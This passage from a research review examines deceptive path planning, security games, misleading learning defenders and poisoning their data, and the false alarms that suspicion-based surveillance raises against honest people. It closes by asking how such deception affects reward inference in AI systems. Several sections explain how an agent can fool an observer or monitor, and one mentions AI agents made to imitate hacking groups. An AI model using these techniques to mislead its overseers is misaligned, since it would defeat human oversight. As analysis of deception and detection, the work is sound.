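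In that test, the equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the real goal. A defender who used a cost-based recognizer that assumed honesty, and always protected its top-ranked goal, placed 11. This small difference probably understates the weakness of assuming honesty, because the attackers played the equilibrium strategy and did not tailor their routes to that recognizer. But Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues also found that the two defenders performed equally well on open 20 × 20 grids. Each wasted step in this game gives the defender more time, so long detours rarely help the attacker. In the one-move game, an attacker can gain 1 by giving up 0.2, so trusting the attacker is much more dangerous.

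In an earlier game, *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023), the defender plans for the worst case. A Mover heads for one of two piles of bananas on an open grid while the defender, called the Eater, consumes one banana per step. The Eater can also take half a banana from each pile, and it maximises the smaller of its totals under the two possible goals. With distances like those in the building, it splits its bananas evenly over the 7 ambiguous steps and then eats from whichever pile the Mover approaches. It consumes 8.5 bananas at the real goal, whichever that is. A Mover that visited the decoy first would lose 13.5. Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues conclude that the Mover can still benefit from ambiguity against such an observer, but not from pretending to want the wrong goal.

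### An earlier security game

In *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, Ang, Chan and colleagues (2017) modelled recognition as a game in which an attacker and a defender act at the same time. The attacker moves to a neighbouring location while the defender chooses a target to protect, and the defender scores each time it protects the attacker's target. The attacker cannot see which target the defender is protecting. The model also allows a penalty for each step the attacker takes and a reward for reaching the target.

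A complete strategy would specify a response to every possible history, and the number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the map. Ang and colleagues therefore consider only stationary strategies, which depend on the attacker's current location. The defender can then find the best one by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a quantity under linear constraints. This calculation grows only polynomially with the size of the map. Once the defender has fixed such a strategy, the attacker faces an ordinary shortest-path problem in which crossing a badly protected location adds little to the path's length, so a more complicated strategy would not help.

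They left open whether the defender could do better by remembering the attacker's route. A stationary defender treats all attackers at the same spot alike, even one who has just come from the other target. The defender in the 2025 game also remembers the closest the attacker has come to the more likely goal.

Ang and colleagues also let the defender change the map. In one example with two equally likely targets, the defender scored 10 points for each correct choice and could pick three connections that the attacker would lose 10 points for crossing. The defender's expected score was 30.0 without these penalties and 43.3 with the best three. A faster way to pick the connections, which repeatedly penalises the one the attacker is most likely to use, gave 40.0. Ang and colleagues' approach accounts for how a strategic attacker will respond to the new map, unlike the goal recognition design methods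 described earlier.

### Observers who intervene and defenders who deceive

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, study an observer who can place one obstacle in the agent's path and chooses the one expected to delay the agent most. Suppose a guard can lock one of two doors. Locking the east door adds 10 steps to a trip to the records room, and locking the west door adds 4 steps to a trip to the reading room. The guard should lock the east door if they think the chance that the agent wants the records room is above 4/14, or about 0.29. A deceiver who wants the records room only needs to get the guard's estimate below that threshold, and lowering it further gains nothing.

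Planners designed only to make the observer's beliefs wrong or uncertain do not account for this. On one map, they detoured towards decoys that the observer could not block, so the detours could not affect its choice. The new planner ignored those decoys. It tended to give shorter total routes than the others when the obstacle appeared during what Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window, when the agent's position strongly affects the observer's beliefs and the obstacle strongly affects the agent's route. The window covered steps 1 to 5 on one map and 19 to 30 on the other. Late in the second window, though, an older ambiguous strategy did better. The observer in these tests still assumes that agents are roughly efficient, so the results show how to exploit a fixed recognizer that can act but do not provide an equilibrium defence.

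Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, reverse the roles. The defender knows which of two assets is real, and the attacker has to infer it from where the defender places resources. In their example, on a 4 × 4 grid, asset 0 is real with probability 0.2. The defender first protects asset 0 with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it is a decoy. An attacker who sees asset 0 protected should therefore raise the probability that it is real to about 0.53. At a later junction, this belief makes the two assets equally attractive to attack.

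The defender's expected score was −16.68, 19% better than the −20.6 it would have received if the attacker had known the real asset. Pan and colleagues use this result to distinguish purposeful deception from deception for its own sake. The defender sometimes gives up protection at the real asset, but only because the effect on the attacker's decision is worth more. Their method also works for more than two goals, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of time steps.

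### Misleading a defender who learns

A defender who doesn't know what attackers want can try to learn it from past attacks. Researchers often model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. In security, the leader is usually the defender, who might commit to a patrol schedule.

Commitment can help the guard. If the guard in the one-move game publicly commits to guarding the apparent goal 59% of the time, an honest first move gives the attacker a payoff of 0.41 and a misleading one 0.39, so attackers move honestly. Only 41% reach an unguarded goal, compared with 50% in the equilibrium without commitment. But to choose the right percentage, the guard has to know how much a misleading move lowers the attacker's payoff.

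*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) describes two ways for a leader to learn the follower's payoffs: watching how the follower responds to different strategies, or observing the payoffs themselves. A follower who knows this is happening can change its responses. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) show that followers may have strong incentives to imitate another type of follower and can draw the leader into a highly suboptimal strategy.

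Suppose a guard can watch either the records room or the reading room, but not both at once, and a thief wants only the records room. If the guard knew the thief's goal, he would always watch the records room and the thief would get nothing. So while the guard is learning, the thief acts like someone who values both rooms equally, and tries the reading room whenever the guard watches the records room more than half the time. The guard eventually settles on watching each room half the time. The thief can then go for the records room on every visit and succeed half the time. This is still consistent with valuing both rooms equally, because a thief who did so would have no reason to prefer either room when the guard watches both equally.

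Gan and colleagues also found that a leader can reduce the loss with a policy designed for deceitful followers. But finding the best such policy is computationally intractable, whereas a leader facing truthful followers can find the best strategy in polynomial time.

In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, 2021), the deceiver is one of many attackers. The defender uses a single model for all of them, as park rangers may have to when they find signs of poaching but cannot tell who left them. The model assumes that attackers choose targets by the same kind of exponential rule that cost-based recognizers apply to routes. A parameter λ measures how consistently attackers choose the targets best for them.

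A deceiver can distort this estimate. Suppose one target is worth 1 more to attackers than another, and λ is 1. About 73 of every 100 attacks are then on the better target. If the deceiver adds 25 attacks on the worse one, the estimate of λ drops to about 0.34. The defender now thinks that attackers are careless and may leave the better target underprotected when the deceiver launches its real attack there.

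Because the deceiver controls only some of the data, Butler and colleagues can work out which true values of λ could have led to the distorted estimate. They then choose the defence with the best worst-case result over that range. In simulations, the defender's losses rose rapidly with the deceiver's share of attacks when the defender ignored deception, but much more slowly when the defender used the correction. The correction requires the defender to know the attackers' payoffs and the deceiver's share of the attacks.

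### An observer who learns from every trip

Retraining the observer can defeat an agent that keeps using the same trick. Cao and colleagues ran 400 trips in a row and updated the observer's neural network after each one, using the complete route and the real goal. Liu and colleagues' ambiguous agent gradually lost its advantage because its routes changed little and the network learned to associate them with the goal.

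An agent that adjusted its behaviour after every trip also became less effective at deceiving the observer, because it was adapting to predictions the observer had already revised. Cao and colleagues' own planner, DeMP, makes the same adjustments but also changes its starting strategy every second trip, based on how the observer has been learning. DeMP's routes were slightly longer, but the observer gave the real goal a lower probability against DeMP than against any other method throughout the 400 trips, on both 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 maps.

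In a harder test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer considered most likely. They caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the capture rate rose more slowly for DeMP, the best deceiver.

These tests favour the agent because it sees the observer's predicted probabilities after every trip, and a real intruder would seldom get such precise feedback. The observer also makes only one small update per trip and does not anticipate that the agent will adapt. A better observer might do more, but the one-move game shows a limit to what it could learn. If attackers mislead exactly half the time, a guard with records of a million first moves still cannot predict the next attacker's goal.

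### What the guard has to know

The equilibrium in the one-move game depends on how much an attacker loses by misleading the guard. If the guard thinks this loss is 0.8 when it is really 0.2, the guard will trust the first move 90% of the time. Every attacker will then mislead, and 90% will get through. If the guard instead assumes the loss is zero, the guard will trust the first move half the time, and half the attackers will get through, as in the correct equilibrium. A guard who is unsure of the loss should therefore assume it is low.

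The players' interests must also fit the model. Rostobaya and colleagues assume that whatever helps one side hurts the other equally. This is reasonable if only the protection at the real goal matters, but less so if the guard also wants to avoid annoying visitors or the attacker wants to avoid getting caught. As with any recognizer, the list of possible goals must also be complete, and the 2025 solution handles only two candidate goals.

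An equilibrium strategy may also assume more reasoning than people do. Butler and colleagues avoid equilibrium partly for this reason, citing research suggesting that most players think only a few levels ahead, and partly because their defender has no prior for how the honest attackers behave. Their defender allows for attackers who may be trying to fool a naive defender, but not for attackers who expect it to correct for that deception. This is easier to calculate, but an attacker who thinks one level further could exploit it. A defender with no usable model of the attacker needs another method, such as the anomaly alarm described earlier.

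### When the agent is honest or irrational

The table shows how often attackers reach an unguarded goal in the one-move game, including those who do not respond to the guard's strategy.

| Guard's strategy | Attacker always moves honestly | Attacker always misleads | Attacker's first move is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the first move | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Equilibrium: trust it 60% of the time | 40% | 60% | 50% |
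| Ignore the first move | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The equilibrium guard lets through 40% of honest attackers, all of whom a trusting guard would stop. Against an attacker who always misleads, whatever the cost, it does worse than a guard who tosses a coin. The equilibrium limits the attacker's average gain to 0.4 after subtracting the cost of misleading, but more than half of attackers can still get through.

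The guarantee is stronger when the attacker's wasted effort benefits the defender, as in the game by Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues. In that game, no attacker can do better on average against the equilibrium defender than the equilibrium attacker does, so an honest or confused attacker would not make the defender worse off on average. In the game by Pan and colleagues, the equilibrium defender's score improved from −16.68 to −8.32 when the attacker moved at random.

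But an equilibrium defender does not fully exploit an opponent's habits. When the attacker in that game always went straight for the asset with the higher prior, the equilibrium defender scored −16.68, while a defender who knew about the habit could have scored −16 by always protecting the real asset. However, an attacker who noticed this strategy could identify the real asset from the first allocation and lower the defender's score to −20.6.

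A guard who knows that some attackers are always honest can include them in the game as a separate type. If honest attackers make up less than half of the total, the strategic ones can mislead often enough to keep the first move uninformative, but they can't if honest attackers make up more than half. For example, if 80% of attackers are honest, the apparent goal is the real one at least 80% of the time, so the guard should always trust the first move. The strategic attackers, who make up the other 20%, then all mislead the guard and get through.

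## What does suspicion cost honest agents in security practice?

The defenders in the guarding games face only attackers, so they can never stop an innocent person by mistake. In a real building or computer network, nearly everyone is honest, so a system that looks for hostile agents will mostly assess honest people.

Such systems already monitor public places. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) notes that these systems typically use anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from the usual pattern. Systems that infer a person's plan or goal are mostly still research prototypes.

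### Recovering the actions a hacker hides

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) drops the usual assumption that the recognizer sees every action, because a hacker can often hide some of them. Its example is a small plan library with three goals. To steal data, a hacker scans a system for weaknesses, breaks in, gains full control, copies the data and deletes the event logs. To vandalize a website, the hacker scans, breaks in, changes a page and deletes the logs. The third goal, gathering information, also involves a scan.

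The recognizer can infer a hidden action from a gap in the record. If the record shows someone gaining full control and then changing a web page, the recognizer infers two separate plans, each with its own unseen scan and break-in, because no single goal explains both actions. It can also infer a hidden action from its effects. If the logs have disappeared, someone must have deleted them.

In one example, the recognizer observes a break-in and then missing logs, and it may assume up to three hidden actions. It needs two, a scan and the deletion of the logs, to explain these observations. The third is optional, which leaves nine possible histories. One has no third action, four add a second scan, two add a step that only a thief would take, and two add a step that only a vandal would take. The recognizer therefore assigns theft and vandalism equal probability.

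This method treats every report as true, so it works against a hacker who hides actions but not against one who stages them. Geib and Goldman acknowledge that this assumption is questionable when the agent is hostile. The library also contains no honest goals. If an administrator clears a full log, the recognizer has to infer an unseen scan, break-in and deletion, and every goal it can assign to the administrator is a crime.

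Geib and Goldman implemented the method but did not claim it was efficient. Their 2006 patent, *Probabilistic goal recognition system and method incorporating inferred unobserved actions*, belongs to Honeywell, which suggests commercial interest but does not show that anyone used it.

### Ranking explanations by their cost to the observer

Hostile plans are rare, so a recognizer that ranks explanations by probability will usually put an innocent one first. If it acts on every unlikely explanation, it will raise many false alarms. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka instead multiply the probability of each explanation by the harm the observer would suffer if it were true, and rank the explanations by the result.

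In one example, an airport camera shows a passenger bending down but not whether the passenger is putting a bag down or picking one up. Putting it down has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 10, because the passenger may leave the bag there. Picking it up has a probability of 0.6 and no loss. The expected losses are 4 and 0, so a system that ranks explanations by expected loss ranks putting the bag down first, even though it is less likely.

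An event with a probability of 0.4 is far from rare, however. If only one in 10,000 passengers who bend down is planting a bag, the cost has to be 40,000 to give the same expected cost of 4. The system will then give the same warning about every passenger who bends down to tie a shoelace. The formula also counts only costs to the observer, so an innocent passenger's missed flight has no weight unless the designer adds it.

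The full system first compares the observations with a library of normal behaviour and flags anything that doesn't match. It then ranks the remaining explanations by cost. A person can therefore attract attention by doing something unfamiliar, or something familiar that has a costly explanation.

Repeated evidence makes the second stage more selective. In a simulation with 100 safe drivers and 100 dangerous ones who zigzagged between lanes, each lane change added to the driver's total expected cost. With a suitable threshold, the system flagged every dangerous driver and 1% of the safe ones.

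### How often did the system flag normal people?

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka tested the first stage on paths from hand-labelled video, with random errors added to imitate a camera tracker. It separated normal from abnormal paths perfectly over a range of settings. When they set the tolerance too low, it also flagged people whose only deviation from the normal path was tracking error.

The next test used 164 normal tracks from a commercial camera system. In each of ten rounds, the recognizer learned from about nine tenths of the tracks and judged the rest, so that it judged every track once. It wrongly flagged 4 of the 164. The false alarm rate averaged 2.375% over the ten rounds, but with so few tracks the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 6%.

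There is much less evidence that it catches unusual behaviour in the commercial data. It correctly flagged one person who made a U-turn and one who stood still for a long time. Honest people also turn round when they forget something and stand still while waiting for a friend.

The system assumes a keyhole agent, one that is unaware of being observed or indifferent to it. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that if adversaries know they are being observed, the recognizer has to allow for the possibility that someone who looks innocent is only acting that way. Normal behaviour then no longer clears anyone of suspicion.

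### Attackers who look like staff, or like each other

In computer networks, attackers often use the same tools as honest staff. The Hacker News' *Masters of Imitation* (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike, according to which 81% of attacks use legitimate tools and no malicious software. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in a high figure. But if the figure is even roughly right, many of the actions that reveal an attacker are also part of an administrator's ordinary work.

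*FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which describes a system for defending company networks, explicitly excludes insiders whose actions look exactly like authorized use. The limit is sensible, but it leaves out the situation in which honest staff are most likely to come under suspicion.

*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shinde and Doshi, 2025) presents a method for inferring an attacker's preferences from a computer's logs after a break-in. The method links the events that trace back to the attack, matches them to a short list of actions, and finds the preferences that would make this sequence of actions a good choice. The six possible preferences include avoiding detection, causing serious damage and using advanced techniques. The method does not need a fixed list of goals, but it still assumes the attacker is rational, because it models the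 attacker as an expert.

In six staged attacks, the inferred preferences mostly agreed with descriptions of what the attackers had done. This is weaker support than it seems, because particular actions define each preference. For example, an attacker counts as sophisticated if it gains full control at the moment of entry, so one that held back its best technique would look unsophisticated. Shinde and Doshi also tested only attacks, so their results don't show what the method would infer from an honest user's logs.

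*Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* (2025) uses language models to translate network logs into entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. *SHERLOC* (2026) shows that, even in a simplified mathematical setting, an observed attack generally does not determine the attacker's exact knowledge, capability and objective, which limits all such inference. Its method therefore looks for the whole set of attackers that could have produced the attack.

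Attackers can cast suspicion on an innocent third party by imitating it. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) describes a January 2022 attack on Ukraine in which the attackers posed as Polish hackers in messages they left on government websites. Investigators later linked the attack to Russian military intelligence but still disagree about which group was responsible.

An attacker's techniques are a poor guide to its identity. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) found that 65.8% of the groups in ATT&CK have no technique unique to them. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to act as known hacking groups. In successful attacks, 55% to 80% of the agents' techniques matched the documented profile of the group they were imitating.

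*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes that analysts withhold judgement until one explanation passes a threshold and clearly beats its rivals. In the meantime, they can take measures that make sense under every plausible explanation. Resetting everyone's passwords, for instance, would protect a network without accusing anyone. Pareschi acknowledges that an attacker who understands the method can exploit it, for example by keeping the evidence ambiguous so analysts never reach a conclusion.

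| Work | Tested on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Geib and Goldman | Small worked examples | Prototype, later patented |
| Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka | Simulations and real camera tracks | Prototype |
| Shinde and Doshi | Logs of six staged attacks | Prototype |
| *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights* | Intrusion logs | Prototype, with live use as a future step |
| Pareschi | Two stylised examples | Proposed method |

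### What makes people suspicious?

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues studied human observers directly and defined three kinds of suspicious behaviour. All three depend on a risky goal, meaning one the observer fears.

- Obfuscation keeps the probability of the risky goal about equal to that of some other goal.
- Loitering is aimless behaviour, such as pausing or revisiting the same places, at about the radius of maximum probability from the risky goal.
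- Deception keeps some false goal at least as probable as the real one.

To generate deceptive plans, they wrote a "shoe-tying" algorithm, named after the way film detectives stop to tie a shoelace while following a suspect. The agent goes halfway to its real goal, then heads purposefully for a random place that is not a goal. It repeats this until it is within the radius.

Thirty people recruited online watched videos of agents in three settings. In a warehouse, robots pushed boxes either to storage areas or out through a door, which counted as theft. In a hospital, robots went either to charging points or to MRI scanners, which were dangerous for them to touch. In a delivery network, trucks and planes carried three kinds of chemicals that could make an explosive if all three reached the same place.

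Each person saw 15 videos, one for each of five behaviours in each of three settings. In obfuscation, loitering and deception, the agent always had a risky goal. In the other two behaviours, it went directly to either a safe goal or a risky one. Participants could press "Suspicious", which alerted security and made a "Stop" button available, or "Safe", which ended the video. The study produced 430 valid trials. The table gives the agent's distance from the nearest risky goal at the moment of suspicion.

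| Agent's behaviour | Marked suspicious | Stopped | Marked safe | Mean steps before suspicion | Mean distance at suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23.0% | 12.6% | 52.9% | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 81.0% | 6.0% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 81.6% | 9.2% | 22.3 | 14.6 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 79.1% | 11.6% | 30.2 | 11.6 |

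Participants flagged agents that went directly to a dangerous goal about as often as those that disguised their approach. Disguise mainly delayed suspicion, letting agents get about three steps closer to the risky goal than direct agents did before participants suspected them. This difference was statistically significant when Masters and colleagues analysed the deceptive and obfuscating agents together.

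People stayed in doubt longest about loitering agents, watching them for an average of 8.2 actions between marking them suspicious and stopping them, compared with 4.4 for deceptive agents and 2.5 for agents going directly to a dangerous goal. Masters and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could use a loitering decoy to hold an observer's attention while a second agent goes to the real goal.

Several features of the experiment encouraged suspicion. The instructions for the warehouse and the hospital warned that someone might have manipulated some of the robots. The delivery instructions lacked this warning but mentioned a possible explosion. In all three settings, participants had to look for suspicious activity, and four of the five behaviours they saw led to a risky goal.

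Honest agents were also flagged more often when their work was hard to follow. The odds that participants would flag an agent with a safe goal were 46 times as high in the delivery network as in the hospital, and 6.5 times as high as in the warehouse. These ratios come from small numbers of trials, so they are imprecise. A plausible reason for the difference is that the delivery agents' actions were hard to interpret, as people in preliminary tests had often found.

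### One hostile agent in a thousand

Participants stopped 79.1% of deceptive agents and 12.6% of agents that went directly to a safe goal. Suppose a guard with the same rates watches 999 honest people and one hostile, deceptive person. On average, the guard would stop about 126 of the honest people, and would have a 79% chance of stopping the hostile one. About 1 in 160 of the people stopped would be hostile.

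In the experiment, about 96% of the agents that participants stopped had a risky goal, because about four fifths of all the agents did. If the same participants made errors at the same rates in the building, nearly everyone they stopped would have no risky goal.

Catching more hostile people would barely change the share of stopped people who are hostile. Even if the guard stopped every hostile person, that share would be 1 in 127. For half of those stopped to be hostile, the guard would have to stop fewer than one in a thousand honest people. With the 2.375% false-alarm rate from the camera tracks and perfect detection, the share would be about 1 in 25.

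The 12.6% figure is uncertain because it comes from 11 of 87 trials. If we treat the trials as independent, a plausible range is about 7% to 21%, and between 1 in 90 and 1 in 270 of those stopped would be hostile. The share of people who are hostile matters even more. If it were one in 100, about 1 in 17 of those stopped would be hostile, and if it were one in 100,000, about 1 in 16,000 would be.

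*Detecting and tracking hostile plans in the Hats world* poses this recognition problem in a virtual world, where covert hostile agents hide among many harmless ones. Another approach is to watch a place that honest people have no reason to visit. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) describes a honeypot (a decoy system that attracts attackers) that imitates industrial controls. Some of its 2,400 simulated attackers openly stated a destructive aim, while others invented a maintenance job as cover.

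The paper treats the cover story as evidence that the attacker knew the activity needed an excuse. This inference is reasonable in a decoy system, where nobody has real maintenance to do. On a working system, honest engineers would truthfully give the same explanation, so the same inference would cast suspicion on them.

### Who bears the false alarms?

All the honest agents in the study took an efficient route to a safe goal, so the 12.6% applies only to the agents that should be easiest to recognize as honest. The study did not test honest agents that wandered, hesitated or turned back.

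Suppose 5% of honest visitors move like the study's loiterers, and the guard stops them 81.6% of the time, as in the study. These visitors would account for a quarter of all false stops, and each would be more than six times as likely to be stopped as other honest visitors. The 81.6% rate is probably too high for real visitors, because the study's loiterers eventually went to a risky goal, which may have convinced some participants who were unsure.

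Some disabled people would be in this group. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka want a system to flag people who stand in one place for too long or move too slowly. A visitor who walks with a stick and stops to rest may do both. A recognizer that assigns the wrong costs to actions may also flag a wheelchair user who avoids the stairs. Neither study reports false alarms by disability or age, so we don't know how much more often these people would come under suspicion.

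People who make mistakes, including new employees and visitors who misread signs, are also at risk, as is anyone the cameras track badly. If false alarms were random and occurred at the study's rate, a person who passed the guard on 20 working days would have a 93% chance of being stopped at least once. In practice, false alarms would probably affect some people more than others, because someone who takes the same unusual route every morning can trigger an alarm each time.

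Some honest people hide where they are going. An employee may want to visit the company doctor or a union representative without colleagues seeing. Someone may change routes to avoid a violent former partner, and a whistleblower may want to reach the records room unnoticed. All of these people may meet the formal definition of deception without intending harm. Liu and colleagues, for example, designed their deceptive planner to protect privacy.

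Even a perfect detector of deception would flag honest people who conceal their destination for private reasons. If one visitor in 1,000 is hostile and one honest visitor in 50 conceals a destination, only about 1 in 21 of the deceivers is hostile. More observation can make this worse. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe an extension of their system in which repeated events, such as a person avoiding each police officer who passes, add rapidly increasing costs. Someone who has had bad experiences with the police might avoid them for years.

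### When is a false alarm worth it?

The strongest reason to accept false alarms is that a miss can be catastrophic. If each stop takes ten minutes of an innocent person's time, the 160 stops needed to catch one hostile person take about 27 hours. Preventing a murder is worth far more than that. Even if only one passenger in ten million is planning to bring down an aircraft, catching one attacker at the same rates would take about 1.6 million stops, or some 30 years of people's time. The passengers on one full aircraft could lose thousands of years of life between them.

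This argument depends on what a stop involves. Ten minutes of questions burdens an honest person far less than an arrest, a missed flight or the loss of a job. The argument also assumes that the stop prevents the attack. A guard who has stopped 150 honest people in a row may wave the next person through after a glance, and an attacker who knows what triggers the alarm may avoid it.

A second look can spare some innocent people the more serious consequences of suspicion. In the study by Masters and colleagues, participants later stopped only 55% of the safe agents they had marked suspicious, compared with 89% of the deceptive agents they had marked.

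A check that uses different evidence could do better. Suppose the guard asks each person stopped to show a staff badge or name their host, and this clears 90% of the honest people but only 10% of the hostile ones. About 1 in 19 of the people not cleared is hostile, up from 1 in 160. The guard can reserve a search or a call to the police for this smaller group.

The total burden also doesn't show who bears it. If the same slow walkers and private people account for many of the stops, they are inconvenienced for everyone else's safety. Checking every visitor's bag at the door takes more time overall, but it singles nobody out and does not depend on the route a visitor takes.

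## Does the same failure affect reward learning and the testing of AI models?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that scores highly on a reward function its designer wrote. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches an agent, called the demonstrator, and infers a reward function that would explain its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two original motives for this: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving a machine a reward function it can use to act well.

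A reward-learning system usually assumes that the demonstrator is sincere and close to optimal, so it can fail in the same way as a goal recognizer. How much this matters depends on what the system is for. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system built to imitate someone can work with a reward function that misses the person's real intentions, but a system built to find out what someone wants has to get those intentions right.

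### From a list of goals to a space of rewards

A goal is a simple kind of reward function. For example, "get to the records room" becomes "lose one point per step until you arrive". The observer that Cao and colleagues model has a short list of candidate reward functions. It measures how much value the agent's actions lose under each one and converts the losses into probabilities with the usual exponential rule.

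Inverse reinforcement learning usually replaces the list of possible goals with a space of reward functions. One such function might give a visitor 5 points for the reading room and 3 for the records room, and subtract 2 for every flight of stairs. This makes an unlisted goal less of a problem, but many methods calculate the reward from features that a designer chose. If no feature represents the toilets, the system cannot learn that the visitor wants them.

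A larger space of possible reward functions also creates more ambiguity. Suppose we add 5 points for entering the east corridor and subtract 5 for leaving it. Without discounting, every route that passes through the corridor keeps the same total, so watching the visitor cannot show which version of the reward function they have. This ambiguity is harmless because the same behaviour is best under both versions, but other ambiguities matter when the system uses the reward function in a new building.

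The two tasks also differ in their data and time limits. A goal recognizer typically has part of one plan and must infer the goal before the agent finishes. A reward learner typically has many demonstrations and more time, but its mistakes can last longer because a machine may keep acting on the learned reward.

Most reward learners model the demonstrator as perfectly optimal, as following the exponential rule (the Boltzmann model), or as maximising reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably (the maximum causal entropy model). None of these models includes the demonstrator's beliefs about the observer.

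### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly when a wrong model still gives a useful answer. Suppose the system assumes that behaviour follows model f, while the demonstrator really follows g. With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward function R′ that satisfies

f(R′) = g(R)

where R is the real reward function. They call the mistake tolerable if R′ and R have the same optimal behaviour.

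For a system that assumes the Boltzmann model, they proved that this holds if and only if the demonstrator's best actions are always the most probable and every other action has a probability above zero. A visitor who takes the right turn 40% of the time and each of three wrong turns 20% of the time meets this condition, even if the percentages fit no Boltzmann model. A system that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error.

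The condition fails when a deceiver who wants the records room usually turns towards the reading room, or when an honest visitor trusts a misplaced sign. In either case, the system can learn a reward function that recommends the wrong behaviour, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the related point that under a wrong model of behaviour, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's. The system can therefore produce a precise answer without any sign that something is wrong.

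The theorem also requires the system to know how actions change the world and how strongly the demonstrator discounts later rewards. Suppose a visitor has time for one room and picks the reading room, 2 steps away, over the records room, 7 steps away. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, the visitor could value the records room up to three times as much as the reading room. A system that assumes a factor of 0.95 will infer a limit of 1.3 times as much.

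The standard for these results is strict because it requires exactly the same optimal behaviour, whereas a slightly wrong discount might do only slight damage. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add an analysis based on distances between reward functions. They also argue that an error-free model of human behaviour is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

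Missing information can cause similar errors. A doctor may choose a treatment because the patient looks grey, and the choice can look wrong if the medical record doesn't mention this. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's choices look optimal. It is sensible to give doctors the benefit of the doubt in this way, but the same method could also produce an innocent explanation for a deceiver's behaviour.

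### How much do small errors matter?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, such as the exact angle at which a visitor crosses the lobby. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they can construct a demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as you like, yet whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

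The construction gives the demonstrator a peculiar habit at exactly the observed actions. Suppose people with one particular goal very strongly prefer to walk at an angle of 31.4159 degrees, within a range so narrow that their behaviour otherwise looks normal. Walking at that angle is then strong evidence for the goal, but a system that does not know about the habit will miss it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the habit must be tailored to the data.

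The good answer needs two further conditions. The data must identify one best reward function, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward increases cannot become more attractive again as the reward increases further. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · D

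where D measures how far the demonstrator's action probabilities differ from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits. Improving the model of behaviour therefore lowers the limit on the error.

They tested this on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The system had to infer the location of the landing pad. Ten people played, and many of their attempts ended in a crash before the craft moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled attempts and treated it as the true human. They then moved the system's assumed model of the human towards this program in stages. The error in the inferred location fell as the model improved, with no sudden jumps. However, the test involved only one unknown number, and the final model was correct by construction.

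The bound is of little use against a deceiver. If a deceiver always chooses actions that the assumed model gives a probability of 0.01, D is about 4.6. With c = 1, the bound on the expected squared error is then 9.2, but the squared error for a landing-pad location between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1 anyway.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that ordinary biases can also greatly harm inference when a system wrongly assumes the Boltzmann model, including in a driving simulation. But a system that knew the type of bias often did much better, even if it had the bias's strength wrong. A rough model of deception might likewise be better than none, although they did not test deceivers.

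Two recent papers extend this work to other imperfect demonstrators. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a demonstrator who is still learning the task, whereas earlier methods mostly assumed fixed behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies one who follows a reward function close to the real one. The learned reward then works in new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error from limited data. The reward function for a decoy goal is seldom that close to the real one.

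### Is the demonstrator teaching?

Some demonstrators alter their behaviour to help the observer. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call these demonstrators pedagogic, and use "literal" for those who simply pursue the objective. The two types correspond to intended and keyhole recognition, respectively.

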